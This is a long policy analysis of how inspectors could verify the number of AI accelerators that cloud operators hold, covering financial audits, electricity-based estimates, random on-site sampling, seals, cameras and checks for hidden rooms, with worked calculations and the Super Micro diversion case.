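Nvidia is the best case for outsiders because it publishes the relevant revenue and has disclosed how many chips it shipped. By October 2025 it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, about 15% too low. For the preceding Hopper generation, the model gives 4.3 million against Nvidia's 4 million. The Hopper comparison is a weaker test because Epoch AI had raised its price assumptions after an earlier version of the model exceeded Nvidia's count.

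On this record, outsiders can usually estimate a fleet's size to within a factor of two, and sometimes much more closely. That would be too imprecise to reveal a hidden site. An inspector with access to the books should do far better, because invoices would show the prices, mix of models and split between customers that outsiders get wrong. But outsiders do not have to deal with deliberately falsified invoices, so their results are little guide to how well an inspector would handle them.

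### What financial auditors already check

Accounting firms audit all four operators every year, but US auditing standards do not appear to require auditors to count the servers. The PCAOB's *AS 2510* requires auditors to make or observe some physical counts of inventory rather than rely on accounting records alone. Inventory means goods that a company holds to sell or use up, so the standard does not apply to servers that a company keeps to run its business, which are fixed assets.

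For fixed assets, the auditor follows the general rules in AS 1105. These largely let the auditor choose which procedures to use, such as physically examining an asset, examining documents, making inquiries or getting written confirmation from outsiders. Some auditors may well inspect servers, but a clean audit opinion does not prove that anyone counted them. TPUs that Google holds for sale to customers would be inventory, so the stricter rule for inventory would cover them.

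Financial auditors test for completeness, which is the harder part of a fleet audit, but they test it in dollars. A company can record every dollar it spent and still mislabel some of the purchases. For example, if it books a shipment of accelerators as networking equipment, its total assets do not change.

Auditors also disregard errors that are too small to matter to investors. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US securities regulator (SEC), accepts 5% as a first rule of thumb but not as the only test. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined companies' correspondence with the SEC and found that managers most often compared errors with earnings. In most of the cases reviewed, managers judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings.

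If a hyperscaler earns $100 billion a year, the threshold of 5% of earnings is $5 billion, the price of more than 400,000 Ironwoods. Even an error of that size would hardly affect earnings if the operator had booked the chips as something else. For example, if it writes off chips over six years and buildings over forty, booking $5 billion of chips as buildings would raise its pre-tax earnings by only about $0.7 billion a year.

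The SEC staff say that a smaller error can be material if it affects compliance with regulations or conceals an unlawful transaction. If the law required operators to declare their accelerators, an auditor who discovered a false entry for 5,000 of them could not dismiss it because they cost only $60 million. But an auditor looking for errors of billions of dollars is unlikely to discover it. A fleet audit would need to set its threshold in chips and apply something like the inventory rule to data centers.

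### Forged records

An operator can forge all these documents. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks on exported chips as low in effectiveness for this reason, and because companies can hide behind obscure corporate structures. They think such checks alone would work only against violators of low to moderate sophistication. Financial auditors are poorly placed to detect forgeries, since under AS 1105 they are not expected to be experts in authenticating documents.

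Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also treat financial audits only as a supplement to stronger methods. They answer the objection that records can be forged by arguing that forgery is harder when staff can report it, for instance through whistleblower programs. They include suppliers' employees among the possible informants.

I find this reply more convincing for a company than for the governments that Baker and colleagues mainly have in mind. To hide 40,000 Ironwoods, Google would have to conceal about $480 million of purchases. A few employees could help it falsify its own register, but Broadcom would still have records of the invoice and payment, and the memory maker and server assembler would have their own records. Each additional company that has to falsify its books adds people who could expose the scheme and have less to gain from it.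 A government might be able to order its domestic suppliers to cooperate and punish anyone who talked, but an American company has no such power over TSMC or SK Hynix.

An operator could hide chips without forging any records by ordering them through a front company, as in the Sophgo case. The inspector should therefore ask suppliers about every chip made to the operator's design, whoever paid for it.

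## How closely does electricity use reveal the number of chips?

An accelerator needs electricity to run, no matter who paid for it. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include monitoring power consumption, which they class as a way to find hidden sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments can share it more readily.

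Power accounting, as Scher and Thiergart propose it, uses the same data to check declared sites. It starts from the declared chips, but the calculation can also run the other way, from electricity to chips:

accelerators = site power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per accelerator

The overhead ratio is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Most of the rest goes to cooling and electrical losses. The power per accelerator has to include a share of the power used by the ordinary processors, fans and networking around it.

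Suppose a site draws 1 gigawatt (GW), its overhead ratio is 1.1, and each accelerator accounts for 1.5 kilowatts. About 909 megawatts (MW) then reach the computing equipment, enough for 606,000 accelerators. If the power per accelerator could be 10% higher or lower, the site could hold between 551,000 and 673,000.

That range is 122,000 chips wide. Another 5,000 accelerators, the number in Scher and Thiergart's example, would draw about 8 MW with their cooling. That is less than 1% of the site's power, too little to notice in the total. An operator would find it very hard to explain the same 8 MW in a building it had declared as offices. Power accounting therefore works better on a small site with few declared chips than on a large one full of them.

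### What one accelerator draws

The power per accelerator is the hardest of the three figures to establish, especially for in-house chips. Buyers of Nvidia's chips can check the manufacturer's rating themselves. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) gives results for H100s in Kestrel, a US laboratory's supercomputer. The chips are rated at 700 watts, and their peak draw averaged 696 watts under a stress test. Only Google can measure the power of the TPUs in its own data centers, although customers who now receive TPUs on their own premises could measure those.

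The operators have published some power figures. When Google announced Ironwood in 2025, it put a full system of 9,216 chips at nearly 10 megawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per chip. Microsoft rates its Maia 200 at 750 watts, and Meta rated the MTIA chip it described in 2024 at 90 watts. These two ratings cover the chip alone, while Google's figure appears to cover the whole system. Most public figures for Amazon's Trainium are analysts' estimates.

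A megawatt would supply about 11,000 of those MTIA chips or 1,300 Maia 200s, not counting the power used by the servers around them. The inspector therefore has to know which model is installed before converting power into a chip count. Even then the estimate can be imprecise. The Straits Times reports Microsoft's planned Maia deployment in gigawatts and doesn't give a chip count. If the plan came to 3 GW for computing, that would supply 2 million accelerators at 1.5 kilowatts each, or 3 million at 1 kilowatt.

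Operators also run chips below their ratings. Microsoft designed its first Maia chip for up to 700 watts but provisioned only 500 watts for it. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), Meta's engineers explain the reasoning for a site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators. Electricity was the scarce resource, so they looked for the per-chip power limit that would get the most work out of a fixed supply. For each possible limit, they added the chip's power to its share of the power used by the rack's other equipment and the network, then calculated how many chips the supply could support.

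The best power limit was 960 watts, 80% of the 1,200-watt maximum. Each chip works more slowly at that limit, but the site can run enough extra chips to more than make up for it. Meta has applied the same method to its in-house accelerator.

An inspector who used the maximum rating would therefore count too few chips. Suppose that in the 1 GW example, the accelerator itself draws 1.2 of the 1.5 kilowatts and the equipment around it draws the other 0.3. Limiting the accelerator to 80% of its maximum reduces the total to 1.26 kilowatts, so the site can run about 722,000 accelerators, 115,000 more than the inspector expected. A lower limit would allow still more. The operators of the Kuma cluster tested the same H100s at limits of 350, 500 and 700 watts (*Green500*, 2026).

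Operators have a good commercial reason to set such limits, so a low limit is not a sign of cheating. Inspectors need to know the setting, and can check it by choosing racks at random, counting the accelerators in them and metering their power use under a heavy load. They would then not need to trust the operator's published rating either. The operator could change the limit after the inspectors leave, so they would need to repeat the test.

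Few sites contain only one kind of accelerator. Meta's site has an uneven mixture of accelerator, network, storage and ordinary server racks, and a cloud provider's site may use much of its power for computing unrelated to AI. The table shows how each of these complications changes the estimate for the 1 GW site.

| Assumption | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Every accelerator accounts for 1.5 kW | 606,000 |
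| Power per accelerator is uncertain by 10% | 551,000 to 673,000 |
| Ordinary servers take 10% to 30% of the computing power | 424,000 to 545,000 |
| Both of the above | 386,000 to 606,000 |
| Older accelerators at 0.75 kW each take a quarter of the computing power | 758,000 |
| The operator limits its accelerators to 80% of their rating | 722,000 |

Mixed chip generations cause a further problem when the rule concerns computing power instead of the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed capacity into H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's assumptions about which Nvidia chips OpenAI had at each date. It estimates that the 1.9 GW OpenAI used at the end of 2025 supplied 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million, while the 0.2 GW it used two years earlier supplied only 103,000. A gigawatt thus supplied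 roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 900,000 in 2025, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. An inspector who measured a fleet's electricity use perfectly but misjudged its age could therefore be wrong about its computing power by nearly a factor of two.

### Capacity, contracts and meter readings

"Site power" can refer to several quantities. Rated capacity is what the electrical equipment can carry. Contracted capacity is what the utility has agreed to supply, which is often less while a site is still growing. Metered energy is what the site used over a period, and dividing it by the hours in that period gives the average power.

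Suppose a site has equipment for 1 GW and a contract for 800 MW. Its meter recorded 432 gigawatt-hours in a 30-day month, an average of 600 MW. With the same overhead and power per accelerator as before, the rated capacity implies 606,000 accelerators, the contract 485,000 and the meter 364,000. The true number could be any of these or none. For example, the operator may have 485,000 accelerators that are busy three-quarters of the time, or 364,000 that run constantly.

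Meta's site shows how much the capacity figures can differ, even without secrecy. It has 60 main switchboards rated at about 3 MW each, or 180 MW in all. Meta plans on 2.7 MW of computing equipment per switchboard, or 162 MW in all. It used to plan on 2.5 MW, or 150 MW in all, which is the size Ardestani and colleagues give for the site. At 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, the two planning figures imply 108,000 and 100,000 chips. The site has 83,000, which works out to about 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator at 150 MW.

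Adding up capacities further down the system would give a worse estimate. Meta deliberately connects panels and racks whose combined ratings exceed what the switchboard above them can carry, because they rarely all need full power at once.

The overhead ratio also varies. Meta's planning figures imply 1.11, but the measured cooling load rises in summer and has at times exceeded the plan. The ratio also depends on what the operator counts as overhead. The building has no liquid cooling of its own, so Meta cools the GB200s with fan-driven units in the rows beside them. The inspector would have to find out whether the operator counts these units as cooling or as computing.

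Electricity use doesn't reveal chips that are switched off. The Kuma cluster's operators, for example, turned off an extension with 160 smaller Nvidia GPUs during their measurements. A hyperscaler can have far more chips than that in storage until a building is ready. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", Benzinga reported.

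According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take three months to go into service, and about 12 million if they take six. For Google, a three-month delay would mean that about 4 million of its roughly 5 million were running. An inspector who compared purchase records with electricity use could therefore conclude that a fifth of an honest operator's chips were missing. Counting the chips in warehouses separately would account for the difference.

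Idle chips are nearly as hard to detect. Kestrel's H100s drew 72.5 watts each when idle, about a tenth of their peak. Adding each chip's share of the power drawn by the server's idle processors brings that to about 105 watts, so 50,000 idle accelerators would add only as much to a site's load as 3,500 busy ones.

Electricity use can miss idle chips, and how much this matters depends on the purpose of the audit. It matters less for detecting a forbidden training run, because a chip that never runs cannot take part and a chip that starts running will appear on a meter that records continuously. Electricity is weak evidence for enforcing export rules or a limit on how many chips a company may own, because an idle chip counts as much as a busy one.

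### The Microsoft estimates of 2026

The Guardian tried a version of this calculation on Microsoft in August 2026. It reported, from internal company documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million accelerators installed in the middle of the year, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). The newspaper compared that number with much higher estimates based on the data-center capacity Microsoft had discussed publicly.

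*Баланс не сходится* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, estimates the number of Microsoft's accelerators from its power capacity. Microsoft has reported adding 5 GW during its AI expansion, and an internal presentation suggested that it already had 5 GW in 2024. The total of about 10 GW would be enough for about 6.4 million accelerators. But the 2024 figure covered all of Microsoft's computing. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft to double new data center capacity this year*, which draws on leaked documents, describes it only as IT capacity. Other evidence put the AI part of the 2024 capacity at 1.23 GW, which would bring the total to about 6.2 GW, or 4 million accelerators.

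Both estimates allow about 1.56 kilowatts for each accelerator and everything around it, so they differ only in how much of the older capacity they count as running AI. Changing the power per accelerator would not have closed the remaining gap. For 2.2 million chips to use 6.2 GW, each would have to account for 2.8 kilowatts, compared with about 1.8 for Meta's GB200s.

The more likely mistake is assuming that all 5 GW of new capacity was already running accelerators. At 1.56 kilowatts each, 2.2 million accelerators need about 3.4 GW. The numbers would agree if 2.2 GW of the new capacity was in use for AI and the rest was unfinished, empty or running something else. Some evidence supports this. ServerNews reports that in April satellite images showed only part of Microsoft's large Wisconsin site operating, and eWeek says the site became fully operational in June. Microsoft also added a gigawatt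 of capacity in a single quarter, enough for about 640,000 accelerators, so the count in a document only a few months old could be well below the current total. The internal count may also have left out some sites connected with OpenAI.

Microsoft rejected the estimates as inaccurate. Its spokesperson said the company uses many kinds of chips, including its own, and that the calculation relied on wrong assumptions, but did not specify those assumptions. Microsoft does not publish how many accelerators it has, so outsiders cannot check whether the estimates are accurate.

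The episode is good evidence against using announced capacity to count chips. If Microsoft had declared 2.2 million accelerators to a regulator, an inspector using the more careful of the two estimates would have suspected it of hiding another 1.8 million, when the gap may well have come from unfinished buildings. The episode doesn't show whether Microsoft is honest, because nobody outside the company has verified the documents or the capacity.

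The case also doesn't test power accounting as an inspector would do it, because nobody metered a site. It provides little evidence about how well the method would work for in-house chips, because Maia was still a small part of Microsoft's fleet.

### What inspectors could meter

An inspector with access can measure electricity use instead of relying on announced capacity, and mainly has to choose how close to the chips to put the meters. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, but the inspector then has to estimate and subtract the consumption of everything other than the accelerators, which adds error. Metering each chip avoids the subtraction but may require altering the servers to fit a device between every chip and its power supply.

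For Meta's site, the table gives the minimum number of panels, calculated from their maximum rating of 197.5 kilowatts each.

| Metering point | Meters needed for 83,000 accelerators | What the inspector still has to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | a few | cooling, electrical losses and all other computing |
| Main switchboard | 60 | cooling and other computing in the same hall |
| Power panel | at least 760 | network, storage and server racks on the same panel |
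| Accelerator rack | about 2,300 | ordinary processors, fans and network cards |
| Accelerator | 83,000 | nothing |

The middle levels look like the best compromise. A meter on each hall would show whether a hall the operator had declared as storage or ordinary cloud computing was drawing as much power as a hall full of accelerators. If the operator kept its accelerators in separate halls, the calculation could also mostly leave out the share of power going to ordinary servers, which was the largest source of error in the earlier table.

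Many racks already contain meters, and those on the Kuma cluster report each rack's power every second. Readings this frequent may also help show what the chips are doing, which is a separate problem from counting them.

Such built-in readings may be inaccurate. Meta found that the power supplies in its racks consistently overstated the racks' power use because their designers had prioritized safety. Meta therefore relies on sensors in the panels and uses them to correct the rack readings. A rack meter that reads high would make an honest operator appear to have extra chips. An operator hiding chips would want its meters to read low, so the inspector needs either independent meters or a way to test the operator's.

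Even a perfect meter measures only the electricity that passes through it. Baker and colleagues warn that a data center or rack could have hidden power cables or unmetered backup generators, and they would use inspections to look for both.

On-site generation is a larger gap because it is legal, common and sometimes very large. eWeek reports that Microsoft's planned campus at Pecos, Texas, should add about 2 GW. At first it will rely on a gas plant next door that is "behind the meter", meaning its electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. By the formula above, 2 GW could run about 1.2 million accelerators, but the grid operator's records would not include the campus's electricity use until the campus connects to the regional grid.

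An inspector would know about a plant of that size and can meter its generators. If the operator refuses, the inspector can roughly estimate their output from gas deliveries. Gas plants turn perhaps 40% to 55% of the fuel's energy into electricity, depending on their design. Fuel arriving at a rate of 1 GW would yield 400 to 550 MW, enough for 242,000 to 333,000 accelerators. That range is too wide for a count, but the inspector could still detect that a site declared at 100 MW is burning enough fuel for four times as much.

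Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output. These checks work because computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the site has to remove. In a water-cooled hall, the rate of heat removal is the water's flow rate times its temperature rise times the heat needed to warm each kilogram by one degree. Water flowing at 2,400 kilograms a second and warming by 10°C carries away about 100 MW of heat. If the hall's electricity meters show only 80 MW, about 20 MW is bypassing them, enough for about 13,000 accelerators.

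A site's electrical equipment sets an upper limit on its power use. Sixty switchboards rated at 3 MW each cannot supply 300 MW for long, so an operator with a hidden supply would need more switchboards and transformers, which are large and hard to disguise from someone walking around the site. Cooling equipment sets a similar limit. Both limits are loose, because operators install spare units in case some fail.

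To hide a large unmetered power supply, a company would need electricians, equipment suppliers and whoever sold it the fuel or power to keep quiet, just as it would need outsiders to keep quiet about forged invoices. Small amounts are still hard to detect, because 5,000 accelerators add less than 1% to the heat of a 1 GW site, and few flow meters or thermometers in ordinary use are that accurate.

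### What operators must already disclose

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires reporting from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, except those used only for defense or civil protection. A few hundred accelerators are enough to reach that threshold. Under a 2024 regulation, operators report each year to a European database. The figures include the power demand of the site's installed computing equipment, the energy that equipment uses and the site's total energy use.

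The last two give the overhead ratio for each site, so an EU regulator has two of the three figures the formula needs. It lacks the third because the rules require data on computing equipment as a whole and do not separate accelerators from ordinary servers. The EU keeps the figures for individual sites confidential and publishes only totals.

Annual figures also understate the current load of a growing fleet. A site that grows steadily from 100 MW in January to 300 MW in December averages 200 MW over the year, a third less than its December load. An audit would need monthly or continuous readings.

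The United States had no general federal equivalent through 2025. Utilities report their electricity sales to the federal Energy Information Administration by customer class, such as commercial or industrial, so data centers are grouped with shops, offices or factories. Some states and cities require owners of large buildings to report each building's total annual energy use. Hyperscalers also publish sustainability reports, and some of the experts ServerNews cites consider these the most trustworthy public source on Microsoft because independent bodies check them. But a company-wide annual total cannot show how much electricity went to accelerators, let alone to those the company designed itself.

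Reporting on American power plants is more detailed than reporting on American data centers. The Energy Information Administration collects details of plants with a capacity of 1 MW or more, but only if they can exchange power with the grid. A plant that supplies only the data center beside it could therefore be missing from those records until the site connects to the grid.

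## What can inspectors verify by visiting a data center?

Electricity data gives only an estimate of how many accelerators a hall holds. An inspector inside can count the racks, open some of them and check whether particular chips on the operator's list are there. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald calls random visits the "gold standard" for checking exported chips. The auditor checks that the number of servers is about right and inspects a few at random more closely.

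### The visit, step by step

Suppose an operator declares 40,000 accelerators at one site, in 625 racks of 64, with four accelerators on each server tray.

The inspectors get the inventory for the whole fleet before they say which site they will visit. Otherwise, the operator could correct that site's entries and leave the rest false. The inventory lists each accelerator's serial number, model, building, rack, tray and slot, and it includes spares and chips under repair. The inspectors search it for repeated serial numbers and compare it with the suppliers' delivery records.

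When inspectors arrive, the operator updates its list of accelerators to an agreed cut-off time. After that, no accelerator enters or leaves the site unless an inspector records it. A growing site may receive hundreds of chips a day, and without a cut-off each one would look like a discrepancy.

The inspectors draw the sample only after this. Both sides need to trust that the choice is random, so each could supply half of the random-number generator's seed. The checks should follow quickly, because if the inspectors named 300 positions the evening before, an operator with a half-empty hall would only need to make sure those 300 were filled to pass.

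The inspectors then walk to the selected racks, counting all 625 on the way. At each selected rack, the operator's technician moves the running work to another machine, shuts down the tray and slides it out. The inspector checks that the accelerators are the declared model and reads the selected chip's serial number. On a liquid-cooled tray, a metal plate may cover the chip. The inspector would then read the circuit board's number instead and check the server assembler's records to see which chips went onto that board.

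These checks start from the list, so they can reveal listed chips that are missing. To find unlisted chips, the inspectors also pick random locations in the hall, storerooms and repair benches, and check that the serial number of each chip there is on the list. Financial auditors test inventory in both directions for the same reason.

Finally, the inspectors compare the results with the purchase and power records. The purchase records make the sample hard to evade. If an operator has moved 5,000 chips to a secret site, either it leaves them off its list, which then won't match the suppliers' deliveries, or it keeps them on the list and they will be missing from the hall. The inspectors use the power records to check the total. If the computing equipment draws a quarter more power than 40,000 accelerators should need, they should look for another 10,000 accelerators or other equipment that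 explains the difference.

The inspectors also have to keep the evidence, or the next team cannot tell whether a chip has moved. The US government has had trouble with this. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) reviewed 157 checks on foreign buyers, meant to keep exports from reaching Russia and Belarus. In 111 cases, staff had not put the supporting records into the agency's system, and in seven they could not find any documents.

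### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the entries on the list is false, and the inspectors check *n* entries chosen at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding nothing wrong, so the chance of finding at least one discrepancy is about

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

The formula is slightly inaccurate because it assumes inspectors could check the same chip twice, which they would not do, but the error is negligible in a large fleet. For a 95% chance of a discovery, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *f*. The table applies this to a fleet of one million chips.

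| False entries | Share of the fleet | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 300 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5% | about 60 | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | about 600 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 3% |

With a few hundred checks, inspectors would catch a diversion large enough to matter under most domestic rules, but they would almost certainly miss the smuggling of 100 chips.

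The number of checks needed to detect false declarations depends on the fraction that are false and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. Checking a small percentage is therefore not a defect in itself, although the Inspector General's audit criticizes the Bureau of Industry and Security for checking less than 1% of exports. If the agency's roughly 1,500 checks a year were a random sample of one kind of item, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration if 0.2% were false. The more serious finding is that staff chose the checks by differing methods and kept no record of their analysis, so nobody can calculate what the results imply about unchecked exports.

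The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that 5,000 random inspections a year would give more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips to build a supercomputer. This agrees with the formula. At 90% confidence, 5,000 checks are enough to detect a false fraction of about 0.05%, or 2,300 chips in a stock of 5 million.

The formula works only if the checks are independent. If the operator has emptied 1% of its racks, inspectors who save time by checking all 320 accelerators in five racks have only a 5% chance of finding an empty rack. Similarly, if the fleet occupies 25 sites and inspectors visit five, they have an 80% chance of missing a shortfall confined to one site, however carefully they count. They should draw the sample from the whole fleet and then visit every site that has a sampled accelerator.

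If 3,000 checks are split equally among 25 sites, each site gets about 120. A team that needed 20 minutes per tray would finish a site in five working days. Exported chips are spread among many buyers and would require many more trips. Grunewald estimates that inspectors would need about 70 inspections a month per million exported chips to have a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if larger sites get more visits. At 25 hyperscaler sites, 70 inspections a month would mean visiting each site almost three times a month, so an in-house fleet probably needs fewer visits with more checks at each.

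Honest operators make mistakes too. If technicians forget to record some repairs and 0.2% of the entries are wrong as a result, 3,000 checks will turn up about six mismatches, and inspectors would have to trace each one through the repair log. Six mismatches are also consistent with a true mismatch rate of up to about 0.4%, or nearly 4,000 chips in a million, so a pattern among them, such as all six coming from one hall, would justify a larger sample there.

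### Copied labels and moved chips

Without chip-level attestation, inspectors identify a chip mainly by its label, which is easy to copy, so they may check a false entry without recognizing it. If they recognize only a fraction *d* of the false entries they check, the chance that *n* checks find one falls to 1 − (1 − fd)<sup>n</sup>, where *f* is the fraction of entries that are false. For example, if 1% of entries are false and inspectors recognize one in ten of those, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, compared with 95% if they recognized them all. If the substitute chips are indistinguishable from the real ones, even checking every entry would find none.

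A criminal case in New York shows how someone might deceive inspectors. Prosecutors charged three men linked to the US server maker Super Micro Computer with sending servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips to China through a Southeast Asian company. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that they filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas before an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, when the real servers were already in China. It also alleges that before a later Commerce Department inspection, one of the men and a broker used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers.

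The auditors did little to prevent the alleged diversion. Citing the indictment, Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that the August audit covered 2,107 units in three warehouses while Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere, being entertained at the customer's expense. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor in an earlier audit. That defendant also allegedly helped forge leases to suggest that the customer had enough data-center space for its servers.

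Much of this is still only alleged. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the three men pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges, and the third man has not appeared in court.

The replicas only had to look right in a warehouse, but in a working data hall an inspector can ask for a hardware test. The technician could disconnect a selected tray from the network, so that no other machine can do its work, and run a short test program on it while the inspector measures its speed and power use. A replica would immediately fail this test. Spares could be tested the same way on a bench, and they need it more because they are stored in boxes, as the replicas were.

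A test program shows that a real accelerator of about the right speed is present, but not which one. This matters if the operator can move chips between visits. Suppose it declares 10,000 accelerators in each of two halls but has only 15,000 in total. Inspectors visit the first hall, then the second a week later. In between, the operator moves 5,000 accelerators, about 80 racks, from the first hall to the second, so each hall looks full when inspected. The serial numbers would reveal the move unless the operator had also changed the labels.

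An operator of in-house accelerators is better placed to do this than a smuggler because it specifies the labels. It also controls the software that reports serial numbers over the network, so reading the numbers electronically would add little. However, it would need technicians at both halls to keep quiet.

### Seals, cameras and better labels

The simplest way to keep an operator from moving chips between inspections is to visit all the sites at once. With teams of four, 25 sites would require 100 inspectors, all with the right to enter on the same day. This approach also assumes that the operator has no undeclared site from which to borrow chips. Inspectors could instead coordinate visits only among sites within a few hours' drive of each other, which would require fewer people at once and prevent the quickest transfers.

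Seals allow inspectors to visit sites one at a time. Wasil and colleagues point to the seals the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses on nuclear material. Each has its own identifier and shows whether anyone has tampered with it. An inspector who had counted the accelerators in a rack and sealed it could check the seal on the next visit without opening the rack. This assumes that the operator can't copy the seal or reach the trays another way, such as through a side panel.

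Inspectors who rely on seals also have to assume that technicians rarely need to open racks. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite for one supercomputer, a fleet of a million accelerators would need about 12 replaced each day, and fans, cables and memory would fail too. Technicians would therefore have to break seals every day. The inspectors could accept this if a camera recorded each repair and they later resealed the rack, but someone could swap the hardware before they did.

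Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors install cameras. These should point at the chips to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. Each camera needs a tamper-evident case and should digitally sign its footage so that the operator can't substitute a recording. Inspectors can choose and test the cameras themselves, and the accelerators don't need to support attestation. The method works only if the inspectors keep control of the camera's signing key, nothing blocks the view, and a person or software monitors the footage. Even then, a camera in the aisle can't record what a technician does inside a server tray.

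Inspectors can also monitor what enters and leaves a data center. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every departing truck for a banned missile, without needing to inspect everything inside the factory. In a data center, inspectors could start with a full count of the accelerators, then add those that arrive and subtract those that leave. Accelerators are harder to track than missiles because one person can carry a few out by hand. But 5,000 of them in their racks would fill several trucks, so gate records showing no such shipment would be good evidence that no diversion of that size had occurred.

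To prevent copying, a tag could contain a random pattern that nobody can reproduce, such as reflective particles scattered in clear plastic. Alternatively, inspectors could photograph the microscopic texture of the chip package. The factory would record each pattern, and inspectors would compare that record with the chip in the data center. This works only if inspectors trust the factory's record and can see the pattern despite the cooling plate. A tag on the circuit board would be easier to see, but it would identify only the board, and someone could replace the chips on it. Accelerators already in use have no factory record, so inspectors could use their patterns only to check whether the chips had changed since the first visit.

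A sealed enclosure around the whole server would combine several of these protections. Baker and colleagues list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved research problems. Ordinary seals and cameras are available now, and they are probably good enough against a company that fears exposure by its own staff, but not against a state with a laboratory for copying seals.

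Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the main check on AI, with visits as a backup. The IAEA already relies heavily on cameras and seals, and its roughly 3,000 verification activities a year average little more than two for each of its 1,300 or more facilities. But for accelerators, some random visits should continue even when nothing looks wrong, because opening trays is the only one of these checks that would find a chip replaced during a repair.

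### Checking for hidden rooms

A random sample of rack positions will miss any racks in a room that the operator has left off the floor plan. Nuclear inspectors address this problem through design information verification. The state gives them the plans of a facility, and they check the building against the plans, during construction and later, for undeclared rooms, pipes or equipment.

Inspectors would need the data center's floor plans and the diagrams of its electrical, cooling and network systems. They would start by measuring the building to look for undeclared space. Suppose a one-story building covers 20,000 square meters, the declared rooms add up to 18,500, and walls and shafts take up another 900. That leaves 600 square meters unexplained. If each rack needs about 3 square meters, including its share of the aisle, a hidden room of that size could hold 200 racks, or 12,800 accelerators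 at 64 per rack.

Those accelerators would also need about 19 MW of power, enough cooling to remove the same amount of heat, and a network connection. The inspectors can therefore follow every large cable and cooling pipe from its source and check that it ends in a declared room. An operator could forge a floor plan fairly easily, but hiding cables that carry 19 MW through a building would be much harder.

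Inspectors can best do this check before the builders close the walls and bury the cables. It is too late for existing halls, but hyperscalers are still building quickly, and inspectors could check each new building during construction. They would have to return after major changes, since an operator could convert an office or a storeroom into a data hall. The check would miss any separate building the inspectors don't know about.

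### Inspecting by video

Avellar and Grunewald (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2026) compare on-site inspections with remote ones, in which the auditor watches a video feed and tells the person holding the camera where to go. They consider on-site inspections effective but labor-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Remote inspections need fewer resources, but video is easier to stage or manipulate, for example by generating the footage with AI.

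The auditor can make generated footage harder to produce by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking the person to pull out a particular tray and hold a freshly chosen number beside it. This would not help against staging. A camera in the Super Micro warehouses would have shown real boxes with matching serial numbers, and an operator could show the same hall twice and claim it was two sites.

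The saving from video matters most to an agency that has to cover the world. According to Grunewald, the Bureau of Industry and Security has one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The case for video is weaker for a hyperscaler's fleet because the chips are at a limited number of large sites. Grunewald estimates that private auditors could carry out the 70 inspections a month for about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection. A million Ironwood TPUs would cost about $12 billion at Epoch AI's median price, so a year of visits would add only about 0.2% to that, even at ten times Grunewald's estimate.

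Video is more useful between visits. Inspectors could watch a technician break a seal for an urgent repair, or ask to see a missing chip that the operator has since found. They could also use video to decide which sites to visit first, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing when a cheaper check reveals an anomaly.

### Secrecy, uptime and security

Even operators with nothing to hide have reasons to dislike inspections. The layout of a hall can reveal how the operator connects and cools its accelerators, which competitors would like to know. Customers may not want strangers near machines that hold their data. The usual solution is escorted access, in which the operator's staff accompany the inspectors, cover equipment irrelevant to the count, and review photographs before the inspectors take them off site.

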